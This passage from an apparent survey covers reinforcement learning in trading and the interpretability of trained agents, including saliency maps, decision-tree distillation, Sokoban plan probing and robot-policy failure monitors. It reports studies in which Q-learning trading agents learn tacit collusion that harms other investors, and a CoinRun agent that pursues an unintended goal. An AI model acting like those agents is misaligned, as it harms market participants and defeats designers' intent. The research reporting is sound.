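A robotics team can run new trials, but a trading team has only one history of prices and tests every strategy on it. Some strategies will do well by luck. The usual measure of performance is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average annual return − return on a risk-free investment) ÷ standard deviation of annual returns

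A strategy that earns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 when safe government debt pays 2%. The long-run ratio for the US stock market is roughly 0.4.

Suppose a trading strategy has no skill, so its true annualized Sharpe ratio is zero. Measured over T years, its ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, or 0.45 for five years. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill has an expected measured ratio of 2.5 × 0.45, or about 1.1. The chance that at least one of them exceeds 1 is 72%. Reducing the expected highest ratio to 0.5 would take 25 years of data.

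An ordinary search over hyperparameters and seeds can produce 100 policies. They are not independent, because they learn from the same prices, so the best of them should score somewhat below 1.1. But a team that also tries different rewards, inputs and markets soon tests far more than 100 policies.

Lin and colleagues tuned their agents on data from 2022 to 2024, and the settings they selected raised the median return above the benchmark from 6.0% to 13.3% in those years. In the later test period, the number of agents that beat buying and holding rose only from 29 to 35, a difference that chance could easily explain.

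Statistical tests can catch some of these false discoveries. A common one divides the history into blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them and checks whether it falls below the median on the rest. Repeating this with different halves gives an estimate of the probability of overfitting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (Gort, Liu and colleagues, 2022) estimated this probability for deep reinforcement learning agents and rejected those for which it was too high. On ten cryptocurrencies in May and June 2022, the less overfitted agents earned more than the others, an equal-weight portfolio and a market index. The period lasted only eight weeks and included two crashes, so the result is weak evidence that the test picks agents that will do well in other conditions.

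### Traders that learn to collude

A backtest also leaves out how other traders would adapt to the agent. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several Q-learning traders had better information than others about an asset's value. Trading heavily on this information moves the price towards the true value, which reduces their profits. They would all earn more if they all traded cautiously, but each could earn even more by trading heavily while the others held back. The Q-learning traders learned to hold back and kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating.

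Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, which arises when there is little random trading to obscure the price, an unusual price triggers retaliation. Suppose two traders each earn 3 points per round when both are cautious and 2 when both trade heavily, while a trader who is the only one to trade heavily earns 4. If one round of this sets off two rounds of heavy trading by both, that trader earns 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 points over three rounds, compared with 9 if both had stayed cautious.

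Trading agents can also all end up cautious without retaliation, because each has wrongly given up on heavy trading. An agent that tries heavy trading and loses money through bad luck lowers its estimate of that action's value and may never try it again. The agent soon corrects an estimate that is too high, because it keeps choosing the action, but an estimate that is too low can last indefinitely.

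The columnist Aaron Brown, in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. The distinction does not change the simulated profits, but it matters legally because American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement. Traders who learned this behaviour separately might therefore harm other investors without breaking that law.

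A stronger objection is that the simulation may not represent a real market well. Yang (2025) notes in a discussion of the paper that it studies the traders' behaviour after their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens, as new competitors arrive and firms replace their algorithms. The simulation shows that learning traders can reach this outcome, but it is not evidence that they have done so in a real market.

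### What banks and trading firms have to show

In April 2026 the three US federal banking regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should validate and monitor their models, have independent staff challenge them, oversee outside suppliers and keep records throughout a model's life.

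The guidance is not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators saying the guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards". KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

It is not entirely clear whether banking regulators' new guidance on model risk management applies to learned policies. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the guidance excludes generative and "agentic" AI but covers other AI models. A hedging policy is technically an agent, but "agentic" usually refers to language models that carry out tasks, so the guidance probably covers it. The regulators plan to ask for more information about banks' use of AI.

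European Union rules in force since 2018 require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it and again before any substantial update. Firms must also limit the price and size of its orders and be able to cancel all of them at once. In the United States, a 2010 rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits or appear to be mistakes. Like a safety filter, these limits work whether or not anyone understands the agent's policy. They can stop an order with an extreme price or size, but not a long series of normal-sized orders that slowly loses money.

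An opaque policy is harder to review independently. A reviewer can work through the Black–Scholes formula and ask where its assumptions fail, but can examine little of a neural network except its test results. Those results can rest on little data, as in Colombi and colleagues' study, where four years of prices contained only 15 independent periods. Zernikov partly addresses the opacity by distilling each hedging policy into a short formula. The formulas kept much of the agents' advantage over Black–Scholes but failed in the same difficult conditions as the agents.

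### Live use at JPMorgan

The best-known live system is JPMorgan's LOXM, which executes clients' share orders. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), citing the Financial Times, reports that LOXM uses deep reinforcement learning and learned from billions of past and simulated trades. LOXM had been handling European shares since early 2017, according to Finance Magnates' *JPMorgan Targeting a Q4 Rollout for its AI Equities Utility, LOXM*, and the bank planned to extend it worldwide.

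LOXM decides how to carry out an order but not what to buy or sell. Human Resources Online reports that a JPMorgan executive said LOXM's prices in the European trials were "significantly better" than its benchmark. Outsiders cannot check this claim without knowing the size of the improvement, the number of orders or the definition of the benchmark. These reports also do not show how much of the system's performance comes from reinforcement learning.

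JP Morgan also began testing deep hedging in October 2021 on its own holdings of cliquets, options whose terms reset on a fixed schedule. Risk.net's *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics* reports that the bank hoped to start live use within months, but this does not confirm that it did.

In 2019 JPMorgan introduced another learned system, a deep neural network to choose how to place currency orders with as little market impact as possible. According to Risk.net's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, the bank later phased it out because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients.

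## Explaining trained agents: Atari, the intensive care unit and Sokoban

JPMorgan wanted models that it could explain to clients, but other people need different kinds of explanation. An engineer whose robot keeps dropping cups needs to know the cause in enough detail to fix it, and can spend weeks finding it. A clinician may have a minute to accept or reject one recommended dose, and needs to see which facts about the patient led to it and whether the system left out any relevant ones. A regulator has to judge how the system will treat thousands of patients, so an explanation of a single dose is of little use.

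An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. Atari games are good for testing explanations because researchers can change the game and see whether the agent reacts as the explanation predicts.

### How a saliency map works

A saliency map is a copy of the agent's screen that highlights the areas with the most influence on its choice. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, computed one as follows:

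1. Run the network on the current frame and record the score it gives each action, before it converts the scores into probabilities.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame and run the network again.
3. Square the change in each action's score, add up the squares and halve the total. This is the patch's saliency.
4. Repeat for patches five pixels apart until they cover the frame.

Suppose the network scores "left" at 2.0 and "right" at 1.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.4, so the ball's saliency is ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.4. Blurring a corner of the wall changes only one score, by 0.1, so the corner's saliency is 0.005. Other methods calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, or hide whole objects instead of patches.

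In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the agent set up its winning shot, the saliency map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, strong agents dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The map lit up where the tunnel was forming, which seemed to show that the agent had learned to aim there.

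### Testing what the maps suggest

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three were checked with further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then ran their own checks in versions of two Atari games that let them move objects or change the score.

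If the Breakout agent recognises tunnels, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when researchers move the wall sideways. Instead, the highlight faded when they moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the highlight either. It depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it was not good evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

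The other game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent played worse by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but not how the agent used it or which change would do the most harm. Measurements over 1,000 frames also found no substantial link between how close enemies were and how strongly the maps highlighted them, although the maps had seemed to highlight close enemies more. Moving the enemies made almost no difference to the highlighting.

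One problem is that blurring creates frames that never occur in the game, so the network's reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally plays. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. They examined only two games and one training algorithm, so other interpretations of saliency maps may still be correct.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games with two automatic tests. One checks whether the saliency map depends on the agent's learned weights, since a map that doesn't can't explain what the agent learned. The other degrades the areas that the map ranks highest and measures the effect on the agent's decisions. The best method depended on the situation. Passing both tests would show that a map picks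 out influential pixels, but an engineer would still have to move the wall to learn whether the agent recognizes those pixels as a tunnel.

Another approach builds the saliency map into the network. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a component that weights parts of the image before the agent chooses an action. These agents performed about as well as ordinary ones. A second design gave more faithful maps but scored slightly lower.

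### Distilling a network into a decision tree

A saliency map covers one frame at a time, while a decision tree can describe a whole policy through questions such as "is the blood pressure below 65?" Distilling a tree only from records of the network's behaviour works badly because one mistake can lead to situations outside the records. Plain imitation of human demonstrations has the same problem.

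VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), therefore lets the tree act during training. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, sets out the steps:

1. Run the latest tree in the environment and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would have chosen there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
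4. Draw a training sample that favours states where a wrong action is costly. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the value of following the network's policy minus the value of the worst action.
5. Train a new tree on the sample and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performed best.

A state on a flat floor, where the worst action might lose a robot 0.1 points, has a weight of 0.1. A state at the top of a staircase, where the worst action might lose 10 points, has a weight of 10, so it appears in the sample 100 times as often. The tree's few questions can then be used for the decisions where a bad action loses the most points.

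VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of those from the same procedure without the weights, and they earned the maximum reward in its tests. Small trees are also easier to verify formally, which was VIPER's original purpose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that other trees offer a better balance of size and performance than VIPER's.

In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles applied distillation to sepsis treatment. They trained deep Q-networks on intensive care records, and the first version matched clinicians' choices only 23.1% of the time. Adding a term that rewards imitating clinicians raised this to 90.6% without lowering the policy's estimated value. They then distilled the policies into shallow decision trees that matched the networks' choices at least 99.8% of the time.

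That last figure is the tree's fidelity, which means that a clinician who reads the tree gets an accurate picture of the network. Neither this figure nor the 90.6% is evidence that the treatment is good. A policy that copied doctors perfectly would score 100% on the second measure without improving treatment. Fidelity can also be high simply because one action is very common. In another set of intensive care records, patients received neither fluids nor vasopressors in 83% of hourly steps, so a tree that always recommended no treatment would match the doctors 83% of the time.

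### When 99% agreement is too low

A tree with high fidelity per action can still differ from the network at some point in most long episodes. If a tree matches the network on 99% of actions and its errors are independent, it matches an entire 200-step episode with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To match 95% of such episodes, it would need a fidelity of 99.97%, or one mismatch in about 3,900 actions. With the 99.8% that Lan and colleagues report, a tree would match about 96% of 18-decision records, but only 67% of 200-step episodes.

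Errors are rarely independent. A tree could match the network on every action in 95% of episodes and disagree on a fifth of the actions in the other 5%, and its average fidelity would still be 99%. More episodes would match from start to finish than if the errors were independent, but the tree might be wrong mainly in emergencies, when someone is most likely to consult it.

Some mismatches also do more harm than others. A tree that copies a walking robot's network perfectly except at the top of the stairs could have a fidelity of 99% and still make the robot fall every time it gets there. Another tree might disagree with the network a fifth of the time but earn the same return, because it disagrees only where two actions are equally good. Developers should therefore report the return the tree earns by itself and its fidelity in dangerous situations, along with its average fidelity.

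The tree's fidelity to the network matters only when the network makes the decisions and the tree explains them. If the tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy and developers can test it directly.

### A blood-pressure policy designed to be read

Researchers can also make a policy readable from the start. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, did this for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, who receive the same two treatments that the AI Clinician recommends for sepsis. Their method makes recommendations only where doctors disagree:

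1. Divide the records of 15,653 intensive care stays into hourly steps, with four possible actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both.
2. Learn a measure of how similar two patients are, giving more weight to variables that help predict what doctors did.
3. Find moments of low blood pressure at which doctors often treated similar patients differently, with at least 20 similar cases for each of two or more treatments.
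4. Group these moments into "decision regions".
5. Treat the regions as the states of a Markov decision process and calculate the best treatment in each. Everywhere else, follow normal practice.

The resulting policy has 19 regions, so it fits on one chart, whereas the AI Clinician has 750 recommendations. The policy is a table rather than a neural network. Limiting it to disagreements also helped with off-policy evaluation, because more of the recorded treatments matched the policy. The effective sample size, roughly the number of records that contribute to an estimate, was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for the doctors' policy. Zhang and colleagues cite effective sample sizes of a few hundred or fewer for earlier attempts on the same data.

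They calculated three policies with different rewards, based on survival, the estimated risk of death and blood pressure. All three scored above current practice, but they were mainly interested in what clinicians could learn by reading the policies. In one region, patients had slightly low blood pressure and otherwise normal results. Doctors often gave these patients vasopressors, while two of the policies recommended no treatment, which seemed reasonable. In two other regions, the policies tended to recommend both treatments for patients who had already received high doses. These recommendations needed further investigation, because extra fluid can enter the lungs and doctors may have had good reason to hesitate.

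Most alarmingly, two of the three policies advised doing nothing for the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the records showed little benefit from treating such patients. Gottesman and colleagues had traced similar advice to a lack of data on untreated patients. A clinician can spot this advice at once on a chart with 19 rows, but to find it in a deep network, someone would first have to think of checking what the network recommends for those patients.

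Clinicians who read earlier versions also asked for more variables and a focus on patients whose mean blood pressure was below 65. After these changes, the survival-based policy's estimated lead over current practice grew from 0.15 to 0.37. This estimate is still off-policy, and confounding may affect some regions.

The table shows what the policy recommends in a region more clearly than why a particular patient belongs there, because the similarity measure combines more than 20 variables. The doctors' decisions were no easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues read the notes for 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's recommendation and found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors when possible, but no reasons for individual treatments.

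### What readability costs

How hard it is to distil a policy into rules or a decision tree depends largely on what the policy observes. Blood pressure and lactate are already meaningful to a clinician, so a short list of rules about them can express a useful policy. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a tree would need an enormous number of tests to recognise a ball. This is consistent with Kohler and colleagues' finding that distillation was harder on Atari games than on simple control problems.

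Some of the performance that seems to be lost by replacing a network with a decision tree is lost because of the method that produces the tree. If VIPER's tree does worse than a network, a better tree of the same size may exist. In intensive care, nobody knows how much worse a readable policy would do than an opaque one, if at all, because no trial has compared them and off-policy estimates are too uncertain to tell.

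### CoinRun: the right score for the wrong goal

A policy can behave perfectly throughout training and still have learned something its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

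The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. Getting the coin and going right earned the same score in every training level, so training did not favour the intended goal.

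We cannot identify an agent's goal from the number of coins it collects either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the usual way collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is poor evidence that the agent was looking for coins.

More varied training largely solves this problem. When Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels, the agents missed it less often. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), trained an agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and it then found coins anywhere. But to vary the training this way, designers have to know which two things always occur together. That is obvious afterwards in CoinRun, whereas a policy trained on hospital records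 might learn from a habit of one ward that nobody has noticed.

A saliency map might not have revealed the wrong goal, because it could highlight the coin simply for marking the end of the level. A faithful decision tree could do better if its inputs included the coin's position, because a tree that never tests that position can't be following the coin. But CoinRun agents receive only pixels, so the most convincing evidence came from moving the coin.

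### Probing a Sokoban agent for plans

Researchers can also find out what an agent is trying to do by looking for its plans inside the network. They have done this with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents use a design called DRC, which has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. Training was model-free, so it didn't require the network to predict the results of its moves.

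Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside the network for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. In each layer, the network stores 32 numbers for every square. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers, using learned weights, for each of five options (up, down, left, right and "never") and predicts the option with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the network did far better than probes that read the board directly.

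*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters. The researchers measured their probes on hard levels with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of actual moves that the probe found. The probe for boxes scored 86.4 out of 100 and the one for the player 72.3. The box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

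Together, the predictions form routes across the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. When a route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

The probes also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual during it. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The circling gave the agent time to plan, but an engineer who saw only the behaviour might have treated it as a fault and trained it away.

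### Changing behaviour by editing the plan

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans to test whether they affect behaviour. They built 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. The agent normally used the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's numbers at squares on the short route, and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random weights of similar size.

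| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made for the purpose. In a harder test on standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the direction of a single push. They succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% of the time when a change to any of the three other directions counted as a success and obvious dead ends were excluded. Edits to the player's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time on average. The network often repaired its plan once the editing stopped. The box plans therefore clearly influence behaviour, but attempts to control the agent by editing them would often fail.

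### Reading every channel

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and inspected all 96 of the network's channels by hand. A channel holds one number for each square of the board. They found that 59 channels store parts of routes. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Another 16 channels hold the next move or the positions of objects, and they could identify no pattern in the remaining 21.

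They checked the labels by erasing the information the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 route channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 cut the share by 10.5%. Edits based on the labels also worked better than edits based on probes. Editing the channels that hold the next move changed the agent's chosen move 99.7% of the time, and editing the box channels did so 86.3% of the time.

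The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan. One group of weights extends each route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Although training was model-free, the network had learned part of a model of how boxes move. The earlier study's probes had found little sign that the network compares rival plans, but the later study found this step in the weights.

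The 2025 study also found a small difference between the training reward and what the network had learned. The agent loses points for every step, but how strongly the network represents a route does not depend on the route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but the agent's score would not have revealed it.

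This is one of the most complete accounts of a trained agent, but it took a series of studies on a network with 1.29 million parameters, and more than a fifth of the network's channels remain unexplained. Sokoban was also an unusually easy case, because each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board. The main mechanisms appeared in four more networks trained with different random seeds, which suggests that a team would not have to repeat all of this work after every training run. Gigaflow's driving policy is about five times as large as the Sokoban network, and Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding model is nearly 4,000 times as large.

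### Looking inside robot models

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to vision-language-action models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found groups of internal units linked to ideas such as speed and direction. They changed robots' behaviour by activating these units, in simulation and on a real arm. Most of the models in this research learned from demonstrations, so the findings may not hold for models later improved through reinforcement learning.

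Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether such models represent a task as "pick up the cup" or as "move to this position". They recorded the internal activity of the model π0.5 during one task, then inserted it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the path of the first task 99.6% of the time. Two other models did so 52% and 57% of the time, so the effect depends on the model's design.

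On a real arm, the inserted activity made the robot switch tasks in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When Grant and colleagues moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when its hand closed on empty air. Without the insertion, it went to the object's new position. The part of the network they replaced therefore holds a location rather than an object. The complete model can still use its cameras to find an object that has moved.

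They also found that instructions sometimes had little effect. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did so anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a linear probe could identify the type of instruction from the model's internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. An engineer who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the robot was following its instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses similar methods to trace where changes in wording take effect inside π0.5 and another robot model.

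To find out what went wrong inside a failing robot, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the policy's internal activity from a small number of active "features", chosen from a large set. It minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

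where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A feature got a name, such as "gripper about to close", only if that description was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, including in new episodes. Forcing a named feature to stay on moved the simulated arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movements in a model called OpenVLA. In π0.5, the arm tended to move in the opposite direction, so an engineer who steered by the labels would have made things worse.

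The named features worked very well for detecting failures but much less well for explaining them. With π0.5 in simulation, they caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used all the internal activity. The system identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and in three of the eight real-robot cases that the researchers could score. The detection is good enough to stop a robot before it does damage, but the engineer still has to find the cause.

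### Is an explanation necessary?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation would sometimes be wrong and the user couldn't tell when. She also disputed the belief that readable models are usually less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

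The philosopher Alex John London replied to this kind of demand in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown that it worked. They have also often had persuasive theories for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, a patient is better off with an opaque system that has passed a good trial than with an interpretable one that has not.

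London's argument is persuasive for insulin dosing, because glucose responds to a dose quickly enough for a modest trial to test a system. Explanations may also do little to change decisions. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study, they did not noticeably affect how often clinicians followed the advice.

No sepsis policy has been tested enough to show that it is reliable. Somebody has to decide whether a policy is safe enough to try on any patient before a large trial can begin. Rudin's argument is stronger here, because a clinician who can read the policy can reject advice to leave the sickest patients untreated before it reaches a ward. The trial would still be necessary, because reading the policy would not show that the remaining advice saves lives.

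Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for robots that work from camera images, since no one has built a readable policy that folds laundry as well as a large network does. Developers of these robots have to rely on testing, which covers only the conditions they tried. Researchers found KataGo's weakness through testing, without having to understand the network, but they had to train an opponent to look for one. Retraining the program did not protect it from new attacks.
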